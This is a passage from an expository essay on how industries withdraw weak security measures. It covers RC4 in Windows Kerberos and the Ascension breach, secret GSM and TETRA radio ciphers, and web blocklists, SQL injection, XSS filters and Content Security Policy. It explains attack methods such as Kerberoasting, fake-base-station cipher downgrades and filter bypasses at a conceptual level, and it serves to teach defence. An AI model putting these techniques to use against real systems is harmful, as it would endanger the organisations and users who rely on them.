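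RFC 7465 applied only to TLS, not to Kerberos. In October 2018 the IETF published *Deprecate Triple-DES (3DES) and RC4 in Kerberos* (Kaduk and Short, 2018), which said that the process of deprecating RC4 in Kerberos should begin. Microsoft engineers had helped write both documents, Popov the first and Short the second. Windows had supported AES for Kerberos since 2008, yet in October 2024 Microsoft (2024) acknowledged that RC4 was still enabled by default.

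Like NIST's ban on SHA-1, the IETF's ban on RC4 covered only what the issuing body controlled. The IETF writes protocols and has no say over how Microsoft configures Windows. Administrators could have disabled RC4 themselves at any time, but Microsoft left it on by default, so it stayed on for those who never looked at the setting.

### The Ascension breach

In 2024 criminals attacked Ascension, one of the largest nonprofit hospital systems in the United States. Wyden (2025), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden to the Federal Trade Commission, gives Ascension's account. In February a contractor using an Ascension laptop clicked a malicious link in a Bing search result and downloaded malware. The intruders used Kerberoasting to get into privileged accounts on the Active Directory server. From there they sent ransomware to thousands of computers, and they stole data on 5.6 million patients.

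Wyden's staff raised the problem with Microsoft in July 2024. That October, the company published advice on preventing Kerberoasting and promised an update that would disable RC4 by default. Wyden complained that Microsoft had published the advice in a highly technical post on an obscure part of its website on a Friday afternoon, and that the update had still not arrived eleven months later. On 10 September 2025, he asked the commission to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". He wrote that organizations can change the default settings but most do not.

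Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1% of its traffic but that disabling it completely would break many customers' systems, according to CyberScoop's *Wyden calls on FTC to investigate Microsoft for ‘gross cybersecurity negligence’*. The concern about breaking systems is reasonable, since a website that loses RC4 fails for some visitors, but a hospital that can't issue tickets may lose access to its own servers. The 0.1% figure, though, is a weak reason to keep RC4 on by default. Low use suggests that removing RC4 would disrupt few connections, but it doesn't show that attackers have few opportunities, because an attacker can ask for an RC4 ticket on a network where ordinary computers always use AES.

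### Microsoft changes the default

Microsoft changed the default in 2026, in three steps set out in Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026).

| Windows update | Change on domain controllers | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | Log a warning when an account with no cipher setting still depends on RC4 | None needed, since nothing stops working |
| 14 April 2026 | Issue only AES tickets for accounts with no cipher setting | Return to warnings only |
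| 14 July 2026 | Same rule, without the warnings-only mode | Explicitly allow RC4 |

Microsoft's steps resemble those the browser makers took a decade earlier: find out who still depends on the cipher, stop using it where nobody has asked for it, then remove the fallback. Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) offered scripts for finding remaining uses and a mailbox, named "stillneedrc4", for owners of devices that couldn't handle AES. Some accounts needed only a password reset, which makes Windows create the missing AES keys.

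Microsoft made the April change on schedule (*Second deployment phase for Kerberos RC4 hardening begins*, 2026), and the last phase followed on schedule in July. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026), a notice of 14 July, confirms that the July update removed the option to go back to warnings only.

However, an administrator can still allow RC4 in Windows for a single account or a whole domain. Allowing it for a whole domain leaves every account there exposed to the attack. The domain controller then logs a warning each time the service starts, but Microsoft says it will never block the setting. The company calls such exceptions insecure and temporary. When CyberScoop asked in 2025 about disabling RC4 more broadly, Microsoft said it planned to do so but gave no timetable.

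### Was it the cipher or the password?

Wyden blamed RC4 for the Ascension breach, but Kerberoasting also requires a guessable password. *Is Kerberoasting Still a Risk When AES-256 Kerberos Encryption Is Enabled?* (Shamir, 2025) calls it fundamentally a weak-password problem. Shamir's security firm regularly finds service accounts with passwords so weak that an attacker would crack them at once under either RC4 or AES. He estimates that AES makes cracking about a million times slower than RC4 does, but the test that Green cites implies about 600 times, a more reliable figure because it was measured on a particular graphics card.

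At those speeds, one card would need the following times to try every possibility:

| Password | RC4 ticket | AES ticket |
|---|---|---|
| On a list of a billion likely passwords | a quarter of a second | 2.5 minutes |
| 8 random characters | 18 days | 31 years |
| 14 random characters | 37 billion years | 23 trillion years |

The cipher makes a practical difference only in the middle row, and even there an attacker with a hundred cards could finish the AES search in about four months. Wyden did not say what kind of password the intruders cracked or how long it took. If a person chose it, as people often do for such accounts, it was probably closer to the first row than the middle one, and AES would only have delayed the attack. The weak password therefore probably contributed more to the breach than RC4 did.

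This only partly shifts the blame away from Microsoft. The company recommends passwords of at least 14 characters for service accounts, but Wyden pointed out that Windows did not require that length even for privileged ones. Microsoft also offers managed accounts, for which Windows generates random 120-character passwords, but administrators must opt in. The 2026 updates changed the default cipher but left the choice of password to the administrator, so an attacker can still request an AES ticket for an account with a weak password and try to guess it.

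## Secret ciphers in phones and police radios

RC4 began as a trade secret, and outsiders could study it only after someone anonymously posted the design in 1994. Two other families of ciphers stayed secret as a matter of policy. GSM, a mobile phone system from the late 1980s, encrypted calls with ciphers that companies could see only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s, had similar rules, and police and emergency services in much of the world came to depend on it. Each family included a cipher that its designers had deliberately weakened so that companies could export it, and secrecy made it hard for customers to find out how weak it was.

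### A phone cipher weakened for export

Export rules restricted GSM's original cipher, A5/1, so as networks spread beyond Europe, the industry produced a weaker cipher, A5/2, that it could sell elsewhere. Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2001) estimated that A5/1 had about 130 million users in Europe and A5/2 another 100 million in other markets.

In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out both designs from a GSM phone, and Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green broke A5/2 immediately afterwards. Like RC4, A5/2 is a stream cipher. It generates its keystream from four registers (rows of bits that shift along at each step), one of which controls when the other three move. The setup procedure always sets one bit of the controlling register to 1, whatever value it should have had. As a result, the registers move in the same way during certain pairs of frames (short bursts of the call) about six seconds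 apart. An attacker who knows what both frames contained can then work out the key. In a message that Gilmore (1999) quoted on a mailing list, Green wrote that a purpose-built chip could break A5/2 in five clock cycles.

It is hard for an eavesdropper to know the contents of two frames in advance. Barkan, Biham and Keller removed that requirement in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*, first presented in 2003. Their attack relies on the fact that a GSM phone adds error-correcting bits to the speech before encrypting it, so certain groups of message bits always XOR to zero. If P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ P₃ = 0, then the encrypted bits C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ C₃ equal the keystream bits Z₁ ⊕ Z₂ ⊕ Z₃, so the eavesdropper learns something about the keystream without knowing any of the conversation. With enough of these equations, he can find the key. After a few hours of one-time preparation,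 he needs a few dozen milliseconds of an intercepted call and less than a second on a personal computer.

### How A5/2 endangered stronger ciphers

The attack also worked against networks that used A5/1, as long as the customer's phone supported A5/2.

A GSM phone sends the network a list of the ciphers it supports, and the network selects one. The phone's SIM card computes the encryption key from a secret stored on the card and a random number from the network. This calculation doesn't depend on the cipher selected, so A5/1 and A5/2 use the same key.

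An attacker with a fake base station can sit between the phone and the real network. He forwards the network's random number to the phone and the phone's answer to the network, which then accepts him as the customer. He orders the phone to encrypt with A5/2, finds the key in under a second, and uses it to communicate with the real network under A5/1. The attack works equally well against A5/3, a much better cipher that the industry introduced in 2002. He can then listen to the call, alter it, or make calls at the victim's expense. GSM's mobile data service had its own ciphers, but an attacker could send the phone the random number from a data session, have it encrypt with A5/2, and recover that session's key too.

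The attacker could also have used the fake base station to turn off the phone's encryption, but that would not have revealed the key. Supporting A5/2 therefore made a phone less secure if it could also use a stronger cipher. In 2006 the GSM Association (GSMA), the operators' trade body, told networks with only A5/2 that running without encryption would be preferable.

### Removing A5/2 from new phones

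The industry began to withdraw A5/2 after the 2003 attack, not the 1999 one. GSMA's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004), a proposal from the chairman of its security group, lists fraud and unreliable billing ahead of eavesdropping among the dangers. This may explain the timing, since the 1999 attack mainly threatened the privacy of customers on A5/2 networks, while the 2003 attack could cost any operator money.

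The security group had considered several repairs, including extra authentication and using spare bits of the random number to control which cipher a phone would accept. It concluded that removing A5/2 would be quicker, because phones and base stations needed only a software change. It had also obtained permission to export A5/1 to the networks that used A5/2, so there was no longer a legal reason to keep the weak cipher. The proposed deadline was the end of 2005.

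The ban had to come from 3GPP, which writes the technical specifications for mobile phones. It publishes them in numbered releases, and its *Clarifying the support of algorithms within mobile stations* (2004) prohibited A5/2 only in phones built to Release 6. According to 3GPP's records, extending the ban to older releases took almost three years longer.

| Date | Decision on A5/2 |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | 3GPP bans it from Release 6 phones |
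| March 2006 | 3GPP recommends against it in new phones built to older releases |
| December 2006 | 3GPP rejects a proposal to remove it from those phones |
| July 2007 | GSMA reports that it has closed its withdrawal project |
| September 2007 | 3GPP extends the ban to the older releases |

*Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a history that the open-source phone project Osmocom compiled from meeting reports, describes what delayed the withdrawal. In July 2006 some manufacturers were reluctant to drop A5/2 because operators, mainly in North America, still used it. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010) points out that this was odd, because American operators should always have had access to A5/1. There was also a worry that customers would be alarmed if their phones warned of an unencrypted call, but GSMA noted that operators could turn the warning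 off.

Osmocom calls four years an unacceptable time to respond to such a serious attack. The criticism seems fair, especially since the change needed only software and an alternative already existed. The ban applied to new phones, so anyone who kept an old one remained exposed.

The alternative, A5/1, was also weaker than GSMA suggested. GSMA's 2004 proposal said that no attacks on A5/1 had been published, but Biryukov and colleagues had already described attacks in which a single PC could find an A5/1 key in real time from a small amount of keystream. A5/3 would have been better, but in 2007, five years after it was published, GSMA complained that equipment makers offered virtually no support for it. GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022) still recommends keeping A5/1 available for old devices, although it rates the cipher's security as low. GSMA also expects most operators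 never to read its recommendations and to use their suppliers' defaults.

### TETRA's 80-bit key

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) created the TETRA radio standard and published most of it, but not the ciphers. TEA1 was for general use worldwide, TEA2 for European emergency services, and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA4 saw little use. To see the designs, a manufacturer had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and build protections against reverse engineering into its radios.

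Three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, bought an ordinary Motorola radio and extracted the ciphers from it and its software. After taking control of the radio's main processor, they had to recover a key from a protected part of the chip by measuring differences in how long it took to decrypt data. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reported five vulnerabilities, including one in TEA1 that the researchers considered deliberate.

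TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting. An attacker can search for the compressed key, which has 2^32 possible values (about 4.3 billion) instead of 2^80. The researchers found the key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. Each extra bit doubles the work, so at the same speed a search of all 80-bit keys would take 2^48 minutes, or about 535 million years.

TEA2 and TEA3 use all 80 bits of their keys, and the researchers found no serious weakness in either. But another of the five vulnerabilities affected every TETRA cipher. The keystream depends on the time broadcast by the network, and radios accept this time without checking who sent it. An attacker can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old keystream, which helps decrypt messages recorded earlier.

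At least one government seems to have known about the weakness in TEA1 for years. According to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023), a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about the export of Italian TETRA radios to Iran described their encryption as under 40 bits. Buyers who had not signed the agreement saw only the advertised 80 bits. An ETSI spokeswoman later said that vendors knew of the reduction and could have told customers how to compensate for it.

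### ETSI's first response

Midnight Blue reported its findings to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 but waited until July 2023 to publish them, so that ETSI and the manufacturers had time to prepare fixes. ETSI completed a new set of ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, in October 2022 and kept those secret too.

In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible committee, rejected the word "backdoor". He said that the designers had shortened the key to satisfy export rules and that ETSI would have preferred a stronger one. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption, cites one of TEA1's developers, who gives a similar account. The motive does seem to have been export control, but this matters little to a customer who believed the key had 80 bits.

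Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, since computers had doubled in power every 18 months, but that rate suggests they were not. Over 25 years, computers would have become about 100,000 times faster, so a search that took a minute in 2023 would have taken about 70 days in 1998, or one day with 70 computers. Police forces had opponents who could afford that. Crypto Museum also describes a later demonstration in which a laptop from 1998 broke TEA1.

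He had a better argument about the vulnerabilities other than TEA1's short key. They were all, he said, in the part of the standard that ETSI had published, so secrecy had not hidden them. Meijer and colleagues agree that someone could have found the clock problem without knowing the secret ciphers, but suspect that TETRA's closed nature discouraged people from looking. Their suspicion is plausible, though specialized radio equipment may not have attracted many researchers anyway. The case is at least a warning that publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it.

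When Zetter asked why the new ciphers were secret, Murgatroyd said that governments had strongly recommended it. He acknowledged that ETSI could publish them on its own authority, and when she asked why it didn't, he answered, "I don't know." He did not expect a quick change.

On 14 November 2023, less than four months after the disclosure, ETSI (2023) announced that its members had agreed to make the ciphers public, and it invited academics to review them. Zetter reports in *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* that the decision covered all seven ciphers, old and new, and the specifications for managing keys. ETSI explained that secrecy was common in the early 1990s, but that governments now relied on public ciphers such as AES, and that public scrutiny allowed people to find flaws before equipment was in wide use.

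Outsiders soon began to examine the ciphers. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that TEA4 and TEA7, one of the replacements, have parallels to TEA1's shortened key. Both date from before the decision to publish the ciphers, when buyers could not have found this out.

### A second secret layer

In addition to the encryption between radio and base station, some TETRA users had end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's radio and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. Murgatroyd told Zetter that British users always added it, and iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that people considered it a mitigation for the 2023 vulnerabilities.

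The design of this layer was also secret. In 2025 Midnight Blue extracted a widely used version from a Sepura radio and published it. In one variant, the software reduced a 128-bit AES key to 56 bits. At the speed of the TEA1 search, one laptop would need about 32 years to try every 56-bit key, and a thousand laptops would need 12 days. AES is a public cipher that experts have studied for decades, but that scrutiny did not protect users from the secret software that shortened the key. According to a report quoted in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025), outsiders could not tell who used the weak variant or whether those users knew it was weak.

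The researchers also found that an attacker without the key could insert speech into an encrypted call, and The Stack reports that the recipient could not distinguish it from genuine speech. They planned to demonstrate this in a talk at WHY2025, a hacker camp in the Netherlands, along with an attack that injects data into industrial control networks. In 2023, Murgatroyd had doubted that someone who could decrypt such traffic could also send false commands.

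Two of the findings concerned the encryption between radio and base station. *Digital public authority radio*, from heise online, reports that networks running several ciphers at once were especially vulnerable, and that an ETSI security patch was ineffective. Mixed networks have a problem similar to the one with A5/2. Their ciphers share a network key, so an attacker who recovers it through TEA1 can use it against traffic encrypted with a stronger cipher.

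ETSI's decision to publish did not cover end-to-end encryption, because the TETRA industry association, TCCA, had developed it. Murgatroyd said that suppliers and customers chose the algorithm and key between them and that ETSI had no influence over the choice.

### What each industry gave up

GSMA organized the withdrawal of A5/2 and 3GPP imposed the ban, but manufacturers were not willing to drop the cipher until operators had stopped using it. The phone industry abandoned secrecy more gradually. It published A5/3 in 2002, and GSMA says that new ciphers now undergo public scrutiny, but the industry did not apply this policy to its existing ciphers. The 2004 document that banned A5/2 also required phones to support GEA1 and GEA2, two ciphers for mobile data whose designs were still secret. 3GPP did not decide to ban GEA1 from phones until 2013.

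ETSI, by contrast, gave up secrecy and offered replacement ciphers, but its November 2023 decision did not ban TEA1. Each network's owner has to decide whether to pay for the change, and some need new radios or an export license for a stronger cipher. By the time of the decision, there was little left to keep secret, because Midnight Blue had already published TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3.

In both industries, outsiders exposed the secret ciphers by taking apart equipment that anyone could buy. The standards bodies then decided what to do about the ciphers.

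### When secrecy helps

"Well [obscurity is] also a way of maintaining security," Murgatroyd told Zetter. The American legal scholar Peter Swire took this idea seriously in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), though many security engineers would dismiss it. He argued that disclosing a defense can help both attackers and defenders, and that the circumstances determine who benefits more. Publishing a military convoy's route helps the enemy a great deal and the convoy hardly at all. Publishing the code of a widely used program may tell attackers little they couldn't discover by experiment, while letting many people find and fix its flaws.

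Swire's model explains why hidden defenses often work better in the physical world than in computing. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first attacker, but it won't catch anyone he warns. Hiding a defense helps less when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, and more when the defender can change the defense between attacks.

By these criteria, a cipher built into millions of radios is a poor secret. An attacker can buy a radio and experiment on it for as long as he likes without anyone noticing. If he works out the design, he can publish it, and replacing the cipher takes years. A key is a much better secret because each network has its own and can change it, which is why Kerckhoffs wanted the secrecy of a cipher to rest on the key alone. Designs that stay on a company's own servers, such as a fraud filter or a chatbot's system prompt, fall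 in between. Attackers can still probe them, but the company can watch for probing and change the design within hours.

Secrecy can still be useful as an extra layer of protection. Before the designs of TEA2 and TEA3 became public, an attacker looking for a flaw would first have had to extract them, as Midnight Blue did. Both ciphers were apparently sound, so their users lost little when the designs came out. TEA1, however, depended on secrecy. Anyone who knew its design could break it, so its users had no real protection once the design was public.

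Customers can't tell which kind they have bought unless an independent reviewer tells them. Crypto Museum says that other members of the ETSI expert group that commissioned TEA1 evaluated the design before it became a standard, and that the shortened key was plainly visible in the code. But the reviewers could not tell the public what they had seen. Zetter suggested letting outside researchers examine a secret cipher, give ETSI time to fix any problems, and then publish their findings but not the cipher itself. Murgatroyd could see nothing wrong with that. It would preserve whatever extra protection secrecy provides, and customers would at least learn that an 80-bit key was really a 32-bit one.

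The case for publishing the full design is strongest when attackers can get it anyway and defenders can act on what reviewers find. The timing of publication also matters. When Briceno's work made A5/2 public in 1999, customers had no practical way to remove it from their phones, and the first ban came five years later. Midnight Blue gave the industry about a year and a half before publishing. ETSI, which had started work on a new standard in 2019, finished its new ciphers in that time, but many networks could not have replaced their radios.

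## Web filters that block known-bad input

Many web applications try to stop hostile text with a blocklist, which rejects a set of forbidden inputs and accepts everything else. An attacker can study a blocklist by sending text to the website, seeing whether it gets through, and trying again, without taking anything apart as researchers did with phones and police radios. Blocklists have a poor record as a result, but they are still common. In the best-documented withdrawal, browser makers removed the filters they had built into their browsers.

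### Text that runs as code

SQL is the language in which most programs send commands to a database. SQL injection is possible when a programmer builds such a command by joining pieces of text together. Suppose a club's website looks up a member's email address by pasting the surname between two quotation marks:

`SELECT email FROM members WHERE surname = 'Jones'`

For a member called O'Reilly, the command becomes:

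`SELECT email FROM members WHERE surname = 'O'Reilly'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it reads the surname as O, parses the rest as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker adds an apostrophe on purpose and follows it with valid SQL, so the database may return or delete every member's record.

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a similar attack on another visitor's browser. Web pages contain both text and scripts, which are small programs the browser runs. Many search pages repeat the visitor's search term above the results. If a site does this carelessly, an attacker can make a link whose search term contains a script. Anyone who follows the link gets a page from the real site with the attacker's script in it, and the browser runs that script as though it were the site's own. The script can read what the victim sees or act in the victim's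 name. An attacker can also put the script in a comment, which the site stores and sends to every later reader.

### Why the list is never complete

Oracle kept revising the blocklist in one of its products, and David Litchfield found a way around each revision. Steve Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software flaws, had just read Litchfield's account when he wrote *Blacklist defenses as a breeding ground for vulnerability variants* (2006). The paper uses an imaginary product to show how the same pattern occurs with cross-site scripting (XSS).

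The product first removes anything between script tags, the markers that tell a browser to run a program. The attacker then puts his code in the address of an image. The supplier bans the word that introduces code in an address, so the attacker writes one of its letters as a numeric code, which the browser converts back. The supplier decodes the text before checking it, so the attacker splits the word over two lines. The attacker next moves the code to an attribute that runs it when the mouse passes over the image, then to a different attribute, then from the image to a piece of bold text. With the seventh patch, the supplier gives up and switches to an allowlist, a short list of the only tags and attributes the filter permits.

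The supplier could not have prevented this with more careful planning, because infinitely many texts make a browser run a script and no short rule identifies them all. In a sense the browser's code describes them completely, but that code is enormous, differs between browsers and changes every few weeks. A blocklist is an attempt to summarize it in a few dozen patterns. An allowlist is usually easier to write because the programmer needs to know only what the application requires. MWR CyberSec, a security firm, gives the example of an ID number field, which needs to accept only digits.

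Even a long list fails if the filter and the program behind it interpret the same text differently. MITRE's *CWE-184*, the catalogue entry for incomplete blocklists, describes a filter that searched for dangerous tags without first removing null characters, which are invisible and which browsers ignored. A tag with a null character in the middle did not match the filter's pattern, but the browser still processed it. In another of the entry's examples, a program tries to make text safe by replacing apostrophes with a code that ends in a semicolon. The operating system treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of the next, so the replacement supplies the character an attacker needs to add a command.

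A filter in front of an application also has no information about where the text will end up. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes advice on web security, describes a surname that an application usually displays as ordinary text but in one or two places inserts into a script. Treatment that makes the surname safe to display may not make it safe in a script. If the application then treats the surname again, a name like O'Hara may appear with a stray backslash.

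Blocking more text isn't a good answer, since the characters that attackers need also have honest uses. The programmer Simon Willison called input validation a red herring for this reason. In *What are the best practices to avoid XSS and SQL Injections attacks* (2012), he thought that validating free text, such as names and comments, would lead to sites banning Tim O'Reilly from creating a profile because of the apostrophe in his name.

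MITRE therefore advises, "Do not rely exclusively on detecting disallowed inputs." It recommends using such detection only to notice suspicious activity and relying on other mechanisms for protection. It also warns testers that a blocklist may stop common attacks but miss minor variations, which is the weakness of static tests in general. Developers still rely on incomplete blocklists in new products. The entry's examples now include a text-generation service for language models whose blocklist omitted the backslash used in Windows file paths, which let attackers delete any file.

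### Separating commands from data

A parameterized query prevents SQL injection without any judgment about which text is dangerous. The programmer writes the command first, with a placeholder where the surname will go:

`SELECT email FROM members WHERE surname = ?`

The program then supplies the surname separately. The structure of the command is already fixed, so the database compares the whole of O'Reilly, including the apostrophe, with the surnames in its table. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the database looks for a member with that text as a surname and finds none.

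OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists parameterized queries first among its defenses. It strongly discourages the older method of escaping, in which the program marks each special character in the user's text so that the database treats it as ordinary. The rules for escaping differ between databases, and OWASP says it cannot guarantee that escaping will stop every injection.

Placeholders can't stand for table names, column names, or the sort order (ascending or descending) in a command. OWASP recommends an allowlist for these, in which the program matches the user's choice to one of a few values that the programmer has written out. It also advises giving each application only the database permissions it needs, so that an injection the programmer failed to prevent does less damage. A login page, for example, needs permission to read the table of users but not to change it.

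SQL injection persisted even though an effective fix was known. In a 2024 alert, the US government's cybersecurity agency and the FBI complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw after two decades of published warnings and remedies (CISA, 2024). They were responding to an attack by a criminal group called Cl0p on MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count of 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people affected by the attack.

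This is compatible with David C's view that SQL injection is now rare. Parameterized queries protect only the commands that use them, and a large program may contain thousands of commands. An attacker needs only one that is unprotected. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws* reports that the alert blamed developers' inattention. That seems a little harsh on programmers, since joining pieces of text is the obvious way to build a command and works in testing until someone enters an apostrophe. Tools that use parameters by default probably do more good than reminders to be careful.

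The corresponding fix for XSS is output encoding. Just before the application puts untrusted text into a page, it replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. Modern web frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build sites, do much of this automatically, and OWASP says that applications built with them have fewer XSS flaws. But different parts of a page need different encodings, and in some places no encoding is safe. If users need to write formatted text, the application has to use a sanitizer that allows some tags and removes the rest, and people regularly find ways around sanitizers too. OWASP concludes that no single technique will solve XSS. Databases have a cleaner solution than browsers do, while language models lack even the partial solution that browsers have.

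### The browsers' own filters

Because so many websites had XSS flaws, browser makers tried to protect visitors within the browser. Microsoft introduced its XSS Filter with Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, and Google's Chrome followed with XSS Auditor in 2010. Both looked for script that appeared in both the browser's request and the page the site returned, which suggests that the site copied an attacker's script from a link. The browser could then disable the suspicious script or refuse to show the page.

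Microsoft's original announcement of its filter, quoted in Helme's *Edge to remove XSS Auditor*, said that the filter was not, and never would be, "an XSS panacea". It could not detect a script stored in a comment, for example, because the victim's request doesn't contain the script. text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018), a blog post by Eric Lawrence of Microsoft, says that filters of this kind could address only one of four classes of XSS attack. Even within that class, attackers could adjust an attack until it got past the filter before using it on anyone. Each new bypass worked for weeks or months because browsers took that long to ship an update.

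The filters also created flaws in websites that had none. Internet Explorer's filter at first changed the suspicious part of a page and displayed the rest, and attackers learned to make it change harmless pages in ways that left them vulnerable. Blocking the whole page avoids this problem but allows another attack, because the filter can't distinguish text that a site copied from the request from text that was already on the page. An attacker can load another site's page in a frame inside his own and include a guess at its contents in the request. If the guess is right, the filter finds a match and blocks the frame, and the attacker's page can detect that the frame is empty. By repeating this, he can work out text that browsers are supposed to prevent him from reading.

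In April 2018, Microsoft rebuilt the way its Edge browser, Internet Explorer's successor, downloads pages. The change accidentally reversed the filter's behavior, so that it checked requests within a single site and ignored those from one site to another. Lawrence writes that while working through the many bug reports that followed, the team decided that the filter "had long been on the wrong side of the cost/benefit equation". Microsoft removed the filter in the October 2018 update instead of repairing it.

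At Google, the security engineer Eduardo Vela Nava had also been arguing for removal. His team had spent three months examining every XSS bug in Google's products that set off XSS Auditor, and had found a way past the filter for all of them. Nava also complained, in a comment quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019), that Google's security staff had trouble convincing developers that a bug still needed fixing once the browser had reported blocking the attack. This is direct evidence of false confidence, but it comes from one company, and Nava gave no count of the bugs that developers had left unfixed.

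Google's removal notice came on 15 July 2019. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons:

- "Bypasses abound."
- The filter stopped some legitimate sites from working.
- Once it detected an attack, there was nothing good to do.
- It leaked information from one site to another.
- Fixing all the leaks had proved difficult.

The third reason probably refers to the choice between changing a page and blocking it. Chrome had recently switched from blocking pages back to changing them. Braun had objected in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* that this revived a problem he and a colleague had described in 2013.

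Another Chrome engineer, Mike West, approved the removal the next morning. He wished they "could have made this work" but thought the leaks justified removing it. Google switched the filter off on 5 August, three weeks after the notice, and deleted it from Chrome 78, according to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*. Apple's browser engine, WebKit, kept its version for another two years. In September 2021, Fulgham announced in *Intent to Remove* that WebKit would remove its filter too, because the work of maintaining it far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit". Firefox had never had such a filter.

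Three weeks is quick compared with the years it took to withdraw SHA-1 or RC4. Removing a cipher can stop people from connecting to sites, but no website needed XSS Auditor to work. Sepez rated the compatibility risk as "none" and noted that some sites that had failed in Chrome would start working again. Google could also act alone because it had written the filter and controlled the browser.

Google and Microsoft still took about a decade to decide to remove their filters, and bypasses alone did not persuade them. Researchers had been finding bypasses since the early days of Microsoft's filter, and Microsoft had responded with updates. A filter that catches only some attacks seems worth keeping as long as it does no harm. Google and Microsoft removed theirs once they also considered the broken pages, the leaks, the maintenance and, in Google's case, the bugs that developers saw no need to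 fix.

### An allowlist that let almost everything through

When Microsoft retired its filter, it told customers that they "remain protected thanks to modern standards like Content Security Policy" (quoted in PortSwigger's *XSS protection disappears from Microsoft Edge*). Under a Content Security Policy (CSP), a website sends the browser a set of rules with each page, typically listing the hosts (named servers such as www.example.com) from which the page may load scripts. The browser refuses scripts from anywhere else, including any written directly into the page, so a script inserted by an attacker shouldn't run. CSP is an allowlist, the remedy that Christey's imaginary supplier eventually reached.

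Two years before Microsoft's statement, Google researchers reported in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) that most of these policies did nothing against XSS. They searched a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses and found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts. Many hosts used identical policies, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once. They then checked automatically whether each policy would stop an attacker who had found an XSS flaw from running a script.

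| Policies | Number | Allow scripts written into the page | List an unsafe host | Ineffective against XSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 84.38% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Those meant to limit scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Those without an obvious loophole | 2,437 | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

Of the 22,425 policies meant to limit scripts, only 1,193 passed the automatic checks. The number that can't be bypassed is probably lower, because the checks covered only a few kinds of bypass.

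Most of the failures came from website owners switching off CSP's main protection. Sites commonly had scripts written into their pages, and moving them elsewhere could mean rewriting much of the application. CSP's "unsafe-inline" setting permits such scripts, and 87.63% of the policies used it without the safeguard that would have made it acceptable. With that setting on, the browser also runs scripts that an attacker inserts, because they too are written into the page.

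The stricter policies often failed because of the hosts on their lists. Some hosts offer a service that returns data wrapped in a command, and whoever requests the data chooses the command. An attacker can therefore make a trusted host send a script he chose. Other hosts store copies of AngularJS, a popular programming library that can run instructions found in a page's text. Neither practice is dangerous in itself, so the hosts' owners had no reason to stop. Of the 15 hosts that appeared most often in policies, 14 had a service or file of this kind. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length.

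An allowlist of digits works because the programmer knows exactly what each digit is. Listing a host, however, allows everything it serves, now and in the future, and the person who writes the list has usually never examined that content. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues later used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 prominent sites. They found that even lists that looked secure could contain misspelled or expired addresses, which an attacker can register and use to serve scripts.

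Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed trusting individual scripts instead of hosts. For each page it sends, the server generates a new random value, called a nonce, and puts it in the policy and in the tag of every script that belongs on the page. The browser runs only scripts with the matching nonce. The nonce is the key in Kerckhoffs's terms, because an attacker who knows everything about the site's design still can't guess it.

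Scripts often load other scripts, which don't have the nonce. The researchers therefore added a setting, "strict-dynamic", that lets a trusted script pass its permission to the scripts it loads. They tried this on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. Its earlier policy needed five major changes in 2015 and grew to 15 long addresses, at least one of them unsafe. After the switch to nonces, the policy needed no further changes.

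The researchers worked for Google and were promoting their own proposal, but they acknowledged its limits. A nonce doesn't help if the attacker's text lands inside a script that already has one. If a trusted script takes the address of another script from untrusted input, the new method is worse than a list of hosts, which at least restricts where that script can come from. They still expected nonces to stop a large majority of XSS attacks, based on hundreds of bugs in Google's records. Both they and OWASP treat CSP as a second layer behind output encoding, in case a programmer makes a mistake.

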